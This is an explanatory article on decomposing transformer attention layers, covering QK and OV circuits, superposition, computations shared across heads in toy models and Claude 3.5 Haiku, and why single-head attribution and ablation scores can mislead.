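# Activation-based decomposition of attention layers and the problem of computations shared between heads

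## What does an attention layer compute, and what should a decomposition deliver?

Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, use attention layers to move information from one position in a text to another. Each layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Activation-based decomposition is a family of methods for splitting such a layer into parts that a person can understand, using its activations, the vectors of numbers that the network computes while it processes a text. These methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained networks. A trained layer can spread one computation across several heads, so that it can't be found by examining any single head. Most work on attention has nevertheless treated heads as ready-made parts and studied them one at a time.

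### From the residual stream to a head's output

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. Each layer in turn reads from this vector by multiplying it by a weight matrix, and writes to it by adding its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. In most models, attention layers alternate with MLP layers, which are small feed-forward networks that process each token separately, so information about one token can reach another only through attention.

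We write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The position that receives information is the destination, and the positions it can receive information from are the sources. In a model that predicts the next token, the sources are the destination itself and all earlier positions.

A head begins by computing two short vectors. It multiplies the destination's $x_i$ by its query weights $W_Q$ to get a query, and each source's $x_j$ by its key weights $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of $d_{\text{head}}$, the number of entries in each of these vectors, is the attention score. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give a formula that amounts to this:

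$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into weights that are positive and sum to one, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total over all sources:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

These weights are the attention pattern. For a given destination, they depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score for that destination leaves its pattern unchanged. A score therefore means little without the scores of the competing positions.

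The rest is averaging. The head multiplies each source by its value weights $W_V$ to get a value, averages the values with the weights $A_{ij}$, and multiplies the result by its output weights $W_O$, which bring it back to the full width of the residual stream. The layer adds up the outputs of all its heads:

$$\text{Attn}(x)_i = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_O^h W_V^h\, x_j$$

In the usual textbook description of this last step, the layer stacks the heads' averaged values into one long vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to the description above, because one can cut the large matrix into a block for each head. So within a layer the heads run independently and their outputs add, which makes it tempting to take heads as the units of analysis.

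The formulas omit the normalisation that real models apply to $x$ before each layer, and the bias terms that some models add. Elhage and colleagues treat both as superficial, because one can fold them into nearby weights, up to a scale factor that varies with the input. The formulas also omit position, which matters more. The small language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), uses rotary position embedding, which inserts a rotation between $W_Q^\top$ and $W_K$. The amount of rotation depends on how far apart the two positions are, so the same pair of vectors can get a high score at a distance of one token and a low score at a distance of twenty.

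### The QK and OV circuits

In both formulas the weight matrices turn up in pairs, and one can multiply each pair out:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K \qquad\qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

Elhage and colleagues call these products the QK circuit and the OV circuit of the head. The QK circuit takes a destination and a source and returns a score, which determines where the head attends. The OV circuit takes a source and returns the vector the head would add if it attended only to that source. Both matrices are as wide as the residual stream but have low rank, because the information passes through the shorter query, key and value vectors. In the model of Bushnaq and colleagues, the stream has 768 dimensions and each of the six heads in a layer has 128, so each circuit is a 768 by 768 matrix of rank at most 128.

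Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how separate the two are. Suppose we run the model once, store every head's attention pattern, and then run it again with those patterns held fixed. Apart from normalisation, each attention layer is then a linear function of its input, which makes it one of the easiest network components to analyse. The nonlinear part of attention, and most of the difficulty, is in how the pattern forms.

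The split between the circuits also limits what one head can express. In toy models with a single attention layer and no MLP, Elhage and colleagues found a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit compares "keep" with the current word, "in" or "at", and its OV circuit links "keep" to the predicted word, "mind" or "bay". Neither circuit depends on all three words, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

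### A worked example

Suppose a model has read "The dogs in the garden" and must predict a verb. The verb should be plural because its subject is "dogs", although the nearest noun, "garden", is singular. The head in this example is invented and far smaller than any real one. It can attend to only two source positions, "dogs" and "garden", and "garden" is also the destination.

Let the residual stream have four dimensions, for "a verb comes next", "is the subject", grammatical number (+1 for plural, −1 for singular), and "the coming verb is plural". Then "dogs" has the vector (0, 1, 1, 0) and "garden" has (1, 0, −1, 0). Let the query, key and value each be a single number, so that the scaling factor is 1:

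- $W_Q$ reads the first dimension and doubles it, so the query at "garden" is 2.
- $W_K$ reads the second dimension, so the keys are 1 for "dogs" and 0 for "garden".
- $W_V$ reads the third dimension, so the values are +1 and −1.
- $W_O$ writes to the fourth dimension.

The scores are 2 × 1 = 2 for "dogs" and 2 × 0 = 0 for "garden". Exponentiating gives 7.39 and 1, which sum to 8.39, so the pattern is 0.88 on "dogs" and 0.12 on "garden". The weighted average of the values is 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × (−1) = 0.76. The head adds (0, 0, 0, 0.76) to the residual stream at "garden", which becomes (1, 0, −1, 0.76), and later layers can use the new entry to favour a plural verb.

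Here the QK circuit is a matrix with one nonzero entry, a 2 that links "a verb comes next" at the destination to "is the subject" at the source. The OV circuit also has one nonzero entry, a 1 that copies grammatical number into the slot for the coming verb. Doubling the query weights would raise the score for "dogs" to 4, change the attention pattern to 0.98 and 0.02, and raise the output to 0.96, but the head would still be moving grammatical number.

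### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Unlike in the example, the individual dimensions of a trained network's residual stream usually have no meaning, so researchers look for features: directions in activation space that each stand for one property of the input, such as "is written in French". An activation vector is roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its property is present. In an informal note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah restates both circuits in terms of features. The OV circuit of a copying head maps a feature X to a feature "say X", which makes the model more likely to output X. An induction head has the same kind of OV circuit, and its QK circuit matches a destination token X with a source whose preceding token was also X. If "Ms Okafor" appeared earlier in the text, such a head can attend from a later "Ms" to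 "Okafor" and raise the chance of "Okafor" coming next. Treating each feature as a single direction is an approximation, though. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent work in which meaningful features have a more complicated geometry.

Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The feature directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so reading one feature picks up some interference from others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two on-off features stored in one number as $h = f_1 - f_2$. If at most one feature is on, the sign of $h$ shows which, if any. The code fails only when both are on, because they cancel to zero. If the features are independent and each is on 1% of the time, that happens once in ten thousand inputs, and a decoder that clips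 negative values to zero recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder recovers 50%, however rare the features are. So superposition works well when features are sparse and the decoder is nonlinear. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small trained networks store features in this way, but warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". A component that responds to several features is only weak evidence of superposition because, as Shi and colleagues note, rotating two perpendicular features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features without any superposition.

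A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on a large collection of activations, is the standard tool for finding features that nobody knows in advance. An encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of coefficients, $z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of dictionary directions weighted by those coefficients. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and, in the basic version, penalises large coefficients, so that only a few are nonzero on any input. Researchers then look at the texts on which a coefficient is large and try to name the feature. These names can be convincing even when the dictionary is wrong. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, and that an SAE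 can score well while splitting one feature of the network into several.

### What a decomposition should deliver

Activation-based decomposition works with the activations that enter and leave a layer. It either analyses these activations or fits simpler functions to them, so that the sum of the functions approximates the layer. Parameter decomposition splits the layer's weights into parts that add up to the original weights.

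Either way, one can ask four things of the result. The first is that each unit should do one thing, which for attention means one complete attention function: what it looks for, where it finds it and what it moves. The function of the agreement head above would count as one unit, whether a real model implements it in one head or spreads it over five. Units can be too coarse, and Bushnaq and colleagues observe that without some demand for simplicity, one could declare the whole model a single part. Units can also be too fine. A method with a large enough dictionary could give every training example its own unit, memorising the data without finding any general pattern.

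A decomposition should also explain why the layer attended where it did. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues call this their biggest remaining question in *Progress on Attention*, an informal note from Anthropic's interpretability team. Their example is a model that answers a multiple-choice question by attending to one of the options. A method that takes the attention pattern as given doesn't explain why the model chose that option. Because the softmax compares positions, an explanation also has to cover the positions that received less attention. In the worked example, "dogs" received more attention than "garden" because its key was 1 and the key of "garden" was 0.

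The attention pattern doesn't show what information the layer moved. With the same attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12 but different value weights, the layer could have moved the topic of the sentence, or nothing useful. To describe what moved, we have to name the features that the OV circuit read at the source and the features it wrote at the destination.

The last requirement is that a decomposition stay faithful to the network when the parts it marks as unneeded are removed. Removing them all at once is too weak a test. Suppose that on some input one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Deleting both changes nothing, so the test would pass them as unneeded. But deleting either one alone shifts the output by 5, so the network was using both. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that the unneeded parts be removable in any combination. A real model has too many combinations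 to try them all, so in practice they sample some at random and search for the most damaging ones.

Shi and colleagues make a similar distinction for features. A reconstruction that preserves a model's behaviour when it replaces the original activations supports one level of claim. Mechanistic faithfulness, the highest of their six levels, requires the account to predict the results of changes it was not fitted to. The difference matters most for methods that imitate a layer with functions of a different form. An imitation can match the layer's outputs on its training texts and still poorly predict what the model will do on unfamiliar text or after someone edits the model's weights.

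## How can several heads share one computation?

One attention unit can be spread over several heads, and several units can use the same heads, because nothing in a transformer's design gives each unit its own head, training adjusts all the heads in a layer at once, and later layers receive only the sum of their outputs. Most of what researchers know about how this works comes from toy models, which are tiny networks trained on artificial tasks where the researchers chose what there was to learn.

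### Skip-trigrams on too few heads

In a skip-trigram such as "keep … in mind", an earlier token and the current token together predict the next one, whatever text lies between the first two. Researchers write this as [A] … [B] → [C]. One head can't learn both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" without also favouring "keep … in bay".

Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan built a toy model to study this weakness in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). They call skip-trigrams OV-incoherent when different tokens attend back to the same source token and each needs a different output. They trained small one-layer transformers on random token sequences in which certain skip-trigrams appeared more often than chance. When the data contained more incompatible skip-trigrams than the model had heads, the model spread each one across at least two heads.

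The Anthropic team read this as the attention version of superposition. If a network can store more features than it has dimensions, perhaps a layer can store more of these small computations than it has heads. They also warned that studying a head in isolation can be misleading if it carries pieces of several skip-trigrams. But Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting, and the team did not yet know what algorithm the model had learned.

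In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), Tom Conerly, Jermyn and Olah worked out the algorithm for a simpler two-head model. They found that two heads can fit a large number of OV-incoherent skip-trigrams perfectly. An example is the pair [0] … [1] → [4] and [0] … [2] → [5], where the numbers stand for tokens. A logit is the number a model gives each candidate next token before a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities.

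- Head 0 always attends from the current token to itself. If the current token is 1, it raises the logit of 4. If the current token is 2, it raises the logit of 5.
- Head 1 attends to token 0 if there is one, and then adds nothing. If there is no 0, it attends to the current token and subtracts exactly what head 0 added.

Suppose head 0 adds 6 to token 4. If the text contains 0 and ends in 1, token 4 gets 6 + 0 = 6 and the model predicts it. Without the 0, token 4 gets 6 − 6 = 0 and the model predicts no token over the others. Together the two heads implement an if-statement. Adding the rule [0] … [3] → [6] requires new entries in the two OV circuits but no new head. The same scheme would fix the "keep" example. One head would predict "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at", and the other would cancel both predictions unless "keep" came earlier.

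After this, the team was no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description, because that depends on what counts as a unit. If each skip-trigram is a unit, many units share two heads. But the same computation can be described as one lookup and one conditional cancellation, which gives two units for two heads and no superposition. The trained models were also messier than the algorithm, dividing the skip-trigrams between the two heads so that neither had a single clear role.

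Even the clean version would mislead someone studying one head at a time. On any text that contains 0, head 1 adds nothing, so deleting it has no effect. Its role is visible only on texts without the skip-trigram.

### Five units on two heads

In January 2024, Anthropic published a toy model in which the number of units is known because Jermyn, Olah and Conerly built them in. They generated random, fixed OV weights for five heads. For each training example, they generated a residual stream of random numbers and a random attention pattern for each head. The attention patterns and OV weights were highly sparse. The target was the sum of the five heads' outputs, passed through a ReLU.

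The model being trained had only two heads. It received the five attention patterns and learned a matrix that mixes them down to two, and it used the same matrix to mix the five sets of OV weights down to two. If $m_k$ is the pair of numbers that says how strongly unit $k$ loads on each of the two heads, the output before the ReLU multiplies out to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} (m_k \cdot m_l) \sum_j A^k_{ij}\, W^l_{OV}\, x_j$$

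The terms with $k = l$ are the five units. Every other term is interference, which moves unit $l$'s information along unit $k$'s attention pattern. The interference would vanish completely only if the five vectors $m_k$ were perpendicular to each other, but a plane has at most two mutually perpendicular directions. For example, if the five were unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours would interfere with strength 0.31 and the other pairs with −0.81.

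When the team plotted the trained mixing matrix, its geometry strongly resembled that of features in superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The signs of superposition mostly disappeared when the OV circuits were dense instead of sparse. A likely reason is that a sparse OV circuit writes to few dimensions, so each interference term disturbs few entries of the output, and the ReLU resets any entry that should be zero but has become negative.

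Of the toy models here, this is the clearest case of more units than heads. However, it skips the hard part of attention, because the model was given the patterns and learned no queries or keys. Its mixing matrix can also subtract one pattern from another, whereas a softmax produces only positive weights. The experiment therefore supports the claim that two heads can usefully serve five units once suitable patterns exist, but it doesn't test whether a real QK circuit could produce them.

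### Prediction by elimination

The same update refers to related work by Greenspan and Wynroe, who looked for another reason for heads to share a computation. In their task, the destination token is always the same, but the right answer depends on two source tokens at once. They call this kind of sharing OV-coherent superposition. Each input contains two signal tokens, drawn from 1 to 4, among meaningless ones, and ends in a 0, where the model must name the pair. Order doesn't matter and repeats are allowed, so there are ten possible pairs.

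A one-layer model with two heads and no MLP reached perfect accuracy after training. Each head attended almost entirely to one signal token, chosen by a fixed order of priority. One head attended to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The other head used the reverse order: 1, 4, 3, 2.

Suppose the input contains 3 and 4. The first head attends to 3, which implies that there is no 2, because the head would have attended to a 2 if there were one. It raises the logits of the pairs still possible: 3 with 1, 3 with 3, and 3 with 4. The second head attends to 4, which implies that there is no 1, and raises the logits of 4 with 2, 4 with 3, and 4 with 4. Only the pair of 3 and 4 gets a boost from both heads, so the model predicts it. Each head passes on information about tokens it is not attending to, because its QK circuit has ruled some of them out.

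This mechanism is interesting, but it is a weak example of superposition because one head can do the whole task. The head can attend equally to both signal tokens, with each token adding 2 to every pair that combines it with a different token and 3 to its own double. If the signal tokens are 3 and 4, the pair of 3 and 4 gets 2 + 2 = 4, the doubles of 3 and 4 get 3 each, and every other pair gets at most 2. (Attention averages these numbers rather than adding them, but their order stays the same.) The head only needs value vectors with at least four entries, to tell the four signal tokens apart, and the heads in the main experiment had five.

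One of the pair later accepted this objection and conceded that they had used the word "superposition" loosely. However, two heads also solve the task when their vectors have only one entry each, a case where the one-head solution is impossible. Even when the one-head solution was possible, training still spread the task over both heads, so finding a computation in two heads is weak evidence that it requires both.

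### Three tasks on two heads

An invented example shows how a layer could perform more tasks than it has heads by addition alone. Suppose there are three candidate next tokens, a, b and c. Whenever a head is active, it adds the same fixed amounts to their logits. Otherwise, it attends to a token from which its OV circuit moves almost nothing.

| Active heads | a | b | c | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
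| Head 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | a |
| Head 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | b |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 3 | c |

After the softmax, head 1 alone gives 57% to a and 35% to c. With both heads active, c gets 58% and the other two get 21% each. Any contribution to c between 1 and 2 per head would work, since one contribution must be less than 2 and the sum of both must be more than 2. The same method works with more heads. Three heads have seven non-empty combinations, and suitable contributions can give each combination its own answer, though the margins get narrower as the combinations get larger.

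Neither head is solely responsible for c. Labelling each head by its top output would make head 1 an a-head and head 2 a b-head, leaving no head labelled for c. Deleting one head at a time is also misleading, because when both are active, removing either one changes the answer, which makes each look solely responsible.

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) introduced the idea of fitting three tasks into two heads. Its version relies on cancellation. Head X is active in contexts A and B and adds 1 to answer A, 2 to answer B and −2 to answer C. Head Y is active in contexts A and C and adds 1 to answer A, −2 to answer B and 2 to answer C. In context A, both heads are active, so their contributions to answers B and C cancel and answer A receives a total of 2.

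They hoped to find a scheme like this in factual recall, since a language model probably knows more kinds of facts than it has heads. The model would first have to move the relation ("is in the country of") to the final token, where it could determine which heads to combine. They found too little of this movement to support the scheme, so three tasks sharing two heads remains a theoretical possibility for real language models.

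### How heads divide the work

The toy models and the studies of real ones show several arrangements, and it matters which of them a method is meant to detect.

Heads can be redundant copies that attend to the same place and write the same thing. Training does not strongly discourage this, because halving a head's output weights and adding an identical second head leaves the layer's computation unchanged. Several heads may also be necessary, because a head whose value vectors have 128 entries can move at most 128 dimensions of information. A unit that moves more needs several heads with the same attention pattern but different OV circuits. Chughtai and colleagues note that models often have several induction heads, and ask whether such groups, or the name-mover heads that copy names in one well-known circuit, are better thought of as parts of a single head.

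Heads can also write different things that add up or cancel, as in the if-statement above. Chughtai and colleagues give an example outside attention. A model can test whether a number is divisible by 6 by adding 1 to the score for "true" if the number is even, adding another 1 if it is divisible by 3, and giving "false" a constant score of 1.5. Neither part is enough alone, but their sum exceeds 1.5 exactly when both conditions hold.

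Heads can also attend to different source tokens and push towards the same answer. Chughtai and colleagues found this in Pythia-2.8b, an open language model. On the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads attend mainly to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of things connected with it, such as Rome and Italy. Others attend mainly to "country" and the words around it, and raise the scores of many countries without favouring Italy. Mixed heads do both. The model answers "Italy" because both kinds of reading raise its score. The heads that read the subject also raise the scores of things that don't fit the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises "basketball". By the definition of an attention unit used here, reading the subject and reading the relation are two units, since they look for different things in different places. The heads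 contribute to the same answer, which is a weaker kind of sharing than splitting a single unit.

Finally, the heads can sit in different layers, where a later head can read what an earlier one wrote. Jermyn and colleagues looked for this in an 18-layer model by training SAEs on the value vectors of the heads in layers 4 and 10. One SAE trained on both layers needed roughly half as many active features as two separate SAEs, at the same reconstruction error. They count this as significant evidence that attention representations cross layers. It's hard to say how much of the reduction reflects a shared computation, because features persist in the residual stream. A joint SAE would also need fewer active features if the two layers read the same feature for unrelated purposes.

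### What counts as superposition

In the strict sense, superposition requires more things than places to put them. The 2024 blog post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues for this definition and distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, the observation that a component responds to several unrelated concepts. Superposition is only one possible explanation for polysemanticity, and the post applies the same distinction to attention heads. The research note *Gated attention blocks* also uses the strict sense for heads, describing the possibility that a layer implements more behaviours than it has heads.

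Others use "attention superposition" for any unit spread over several heads. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), who train a sparse replacement layer called Lorsa, treat "spread across multiple heads" and "put in attention superposition" as the same thing. Jermyn and colleagues use a similar definition in their test for it. They imitated an attention layer with a large set of features, each with its own learned combination of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to one head, the imitation usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features looked harder to interpret. This is decent evidence that units are spread over heads, but it doesn't establish how many units there are. The researchers chose the number of features, 100,000, and many induction features had nearly identical combinations of heads, so several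 of them could belong to one unit.

The distinction is partly about words, but the two situations call for different tools. If the mixing matrix puts two units on two heads, with $m_1 = (0.71, 0.71)$ and $m_2 = (0.71, -0.71)$, both heads contain both units. The two vectors are perpendicular, so the units don't interfere, and adding and subtracting the two heads recovers them exactly. With five units on two heads, no such combination recovers all the units, so a method has to rely on few of them being active at once, as an SAE does for features.

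Distributed head computation covers any attention unit that several heads carry out together. Attention head superposition is the narrower case in which the layer also has more units than the heads it spreads them over. The January 2024 construction was designed to be an example of both. Redundant copies are distributed but not superposed. The three-task example is ambiguous for the same reason as the skip-trigrams, since one could call c a third unit or the overlap of two. One can't tell which from the logits alone, and would have to know whether the layer looks for something different when the answer is c.

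### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of shared work between heads in a production model. It examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. Haiku receives tokens without their character counts, so it has to track how many characters are in the line so far, compare that with the width of earlier lines, and work out whether the next word still fits. On prose rewrapped to widths between 15 and 150 characters, it reliably placed line breaks by the third line.

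The model stores the character count as a position along a curve in the residual stream. The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that a six-dimensional space captures 95% of the variation between these averages. The output of each head in the first layer moves almost along a straight line, and the curve appears only when the heads' outputs are added together. Five important heads in the first layer predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

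Each of the counting heads in the first layer makes a crude estimate. For a certain number of tokens after a line break, the head attends to the break. After that, it spreads its attention over recent tokens, up to some maximum range. Its OV circuit converts this attention pattern into a character count at about four characters per token. For example, a head might attend to the break for ten tokens and then have a range of ten more (these figures are invented). While it attends to the break, it writes a count of around 40. Once the break is out of range, at least twenty tokens have passed, and it writes a count of around 80. It then corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Different heads switch at different distances, so their sum locates the current token much better than any single head could.

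Gurnee and colleagues also explain why one head isn't enough to produce a strongly curved representation. A head's output is a weighted average of its inputs, passed through a linear map, so it can't curve much more than its inputs do. Unless an MLP contributes, the model needs several heads that each produce part of the curvature.

Several heads also share the work of comparing the character count with the line width. Boundary heads attend to an earlier line break, where the model stores the width of that line. Their QK circuits align each character count with a slightly larger line width, so the attention score is high when the current line is nearly full. One boundary head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Two more heads in the same layer respond most strongly to changes at other distances, and the sum of all three heads' outputs separates every value in the relevant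 range.

Some of this evidence is causal. Deleting the six-dimensional space hurts line-break prediction and little else, and replacing the activation with the average for a different count changes where the model breaks the line. These experiments are stronger evidence for the shared representation than for each head's part in it. Another experiment tests the heads directly. Some counting heads also attend to "@@", a marker in listings of code changes, and inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction. So these heads have other functions too, although nobody has counted the units they carry. On present evidence, this is distributed head computation, but whether it is also superposition is unknown.

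It is also unclear how far the finding generalises. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in two Gemma models and a Qwen model, using bracket depth, indentation, table position and number size. They found clean one-dimensional curves where the model can compute the quantity locally from token identity. Where it has to combine information across positions, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. This is a problem for studying attention, whose function is to combine information across positions. Haiku's character count is also a sum over many positions, so it may be an unusually tidy case.

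## What do scores for single heads show and miss?

Many studies of attention layers score each head by how much it affects the model's output on some task. This seems like a natural way to divide the layer's work, since the heads' outputs add up. Different ways of measuring the effect can give the same head different scores.

### Reading, deleting and replacing a head's output

Direct logit attribution reads a head's contribution off its output. The model computes its logits by multiplying the final residual stream, after normalisation, by an unembedding matrix, which holds one vector $u_t$ for each token $t$. The residual stream is a sum, so each logit is a sum too. The part of token $t$'s logit that comes directly from head $h$ is

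$$D_h(t) = \frac{u_t^\top o_h}{\sigma}$$

Here $o_h$ is the head's output at the final position and $\sigma$ is the normalisation factor from the ordinary run. To compare two candidate answers, one subtracts their scores. This measure leaves out what later layers do with the head's output, so a head that affects the answer only through other heads can score zero and still be essential.

Ablation includes those later consequences because it replaces the head's output, runs the rest of the model and measures how much the result changes. The simplest replacement is a vector of zeros, but zero is an arbitrary choice, since later layers may rely on the head's average output. Mean ablation therefore uses that average, computed over a set of similar texts.

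Activation patching takes the replacement from a second prompt that calls for a different answer. For "The dogs in the garden", the second prompt might be "The dog in the garden". Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the effect of a component $n$, such as a head, in a way that amounts to

$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(x^{\text{clean}} \mid n \leftarrow n(x^{\text{noise}})\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(x^{\text{clean}}\big)$$

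where $x^{\text{clean}}$ is the original prompt, $x^{\text{noise}}$ is the second one, and $\mathcal{L}$ is any number that measures the behaviour, such as the difference between two logits. The result shows whether the head carries information that differs between the prompts. A head that does the same thing on both scores zero, even if the model couldn't do the task without it.

A head's score can depend on what replaces its output. In the two-head if-statement for skip-trigrams, direct attribution and zero ablation both give the cancelling head a score of 0 if the text contains token 0. Patching in the head's output from the same text without the 0 subtracts 6 from the right answer's logit, which shows that the head suppresses that answer when 0 is absent.

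Path patching tests whether one head affects the answer through another. It changes what the first head sends to one chosen receiver, such as the queries of a later head, while every other head still gets the original output. The model then recomputes everything after the receiver.

### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching and used it in what became the standard example of head-by-head analysis. They gave GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Across more than 100,000 examples, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

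The researchers worked backwards from the output. Path patching to the logits picked out three heads that raise "Mary" relative to "John". These heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name, and they seemed to copy it. To test the copying, the researchers passed various names through each head's OV circuit and checked whether the same name came out among the top five tokens. It did more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They then looked for the heads that influence the queries of these three, and then for the heads that influence those. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes:

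| Class | Where its heads attend | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | From "went" to the first "John" | A mark on "went" that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | From the second "John" to the first | The position of the first "John" |
| Induction heads | From the second "John" to "went" | Another pointer to the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | From the final "to" to the second "John" | A signal that steers the name movers away from "John" |
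| Name movers | From the final "to" to "Mary" | A higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | From the final "to" to "Mary" | A lower logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | Varies from head to head | A higher logit for "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

If this account is right and the model finds the correct name by ruling out the repeated one, repeating both names should cause more errors. With "Mary had a good day" inserted in the middle, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, but the results still match the prediction.

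The scores don't show whether the three name movers are redundant copies or parts of one larger attention unit. A head can also be too coarse a unit of analysis. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits the weights of several heads in this circuit into smaller components. In one duplicate token head, a component that responds mainly to "John" contributed most to the attention between the two Johns, and removing it greatly weakened that attention. But the decomposition had no component specific to "Mary", so it doesn't give one component per name.

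### Backup heads and the hydra effect

To check that they had not missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had started to move the name, and the researchers called the eight most influential backup name movers. Before the removal, four of these had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had copied the subject's name more.

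Ablation can make a head with a backup look unimportant, even if that head performs most of a computation on every ordinary text. Because of backups, a circuit can also reproduce the model's output without containing all the parts the model uses. Wang and colleagues therefore tested their circuit for completeness by removing the same set of heads from it and from the full model, then checking whether the two still behaved alike.

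The full circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference, and tests that removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads suggested that it was complete. But a search for the most damaging sets found some whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, nearly the whole original logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads matched the intact model's output slightly better than the full circuit did, but removing random sets of heads was enough to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete.

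Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. The compensation in that model was usually only partial.

They studied whole attention layers on prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. For each layer, they compared its direct effect on the top answer's logit with the total effect of ablating it. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This was unexpected, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and can also disrupt later layers that depend on it. The two measures also correlated poorly, except in late layers.

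To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer and remeasured the direct effects of all the later layers. In their examples, removing an important attention layer made another attention layer shortly after it contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. Suppose a layer adds 3 to the answer's logit (the figures are invented). If removing it makes a later attention layer add 1.5 more and an MLP layer subtract 1 less, the ablation score is only 0.5. The experiments don't show which heads respond, or whether they also replace the information that other layers would have used.

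### Scores that don't add up

Even without compensation, scores for single heads can misrepresent what the heads do together. In the invented layer that does three tasks with two heads, head 1 adds 2, 0 and 1.5 to the logits of a, b and c, and head 2 adds 0, 2 and 1.5. When both heads are active, c has the highest logit. The table shows c's lead over the other answers with both heads active and after removing one or both.

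| Heads kept | c minus a | c minus b | c minus the better of a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Head 1 only | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Head 2 only | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher scores head 1 by its direct effect on c's lead over a. The score is −0.5, so the head seems to work against c. Removing the head raises that lead from 1 to 1.5, but it also puts b ahead of c by 0.5, so the model now answers b.

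Measuring c against its best rival doesn't solve the problem, because each head alone then scores −0.5, while the pair scores +1. Ablation instead overstates the heads' combined effect. Removing either head lowers the score by 1.5, which suggests a total of 3, but removing both lowers it by only 1. The heads' contributions to each logit add up exactly, but their effects on the lead over the best rival don't, because the best rival changes with the heads that are active.

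Measuring the joint role requires all four rows. It equals the value for both heads, minus the values for each head alone, plus the value for neither, which gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 2. It would be 0 if the two effects simply added. For two heads, this takes four runs of the model, one for each subset, but 26 heads have about 67 million subsets.

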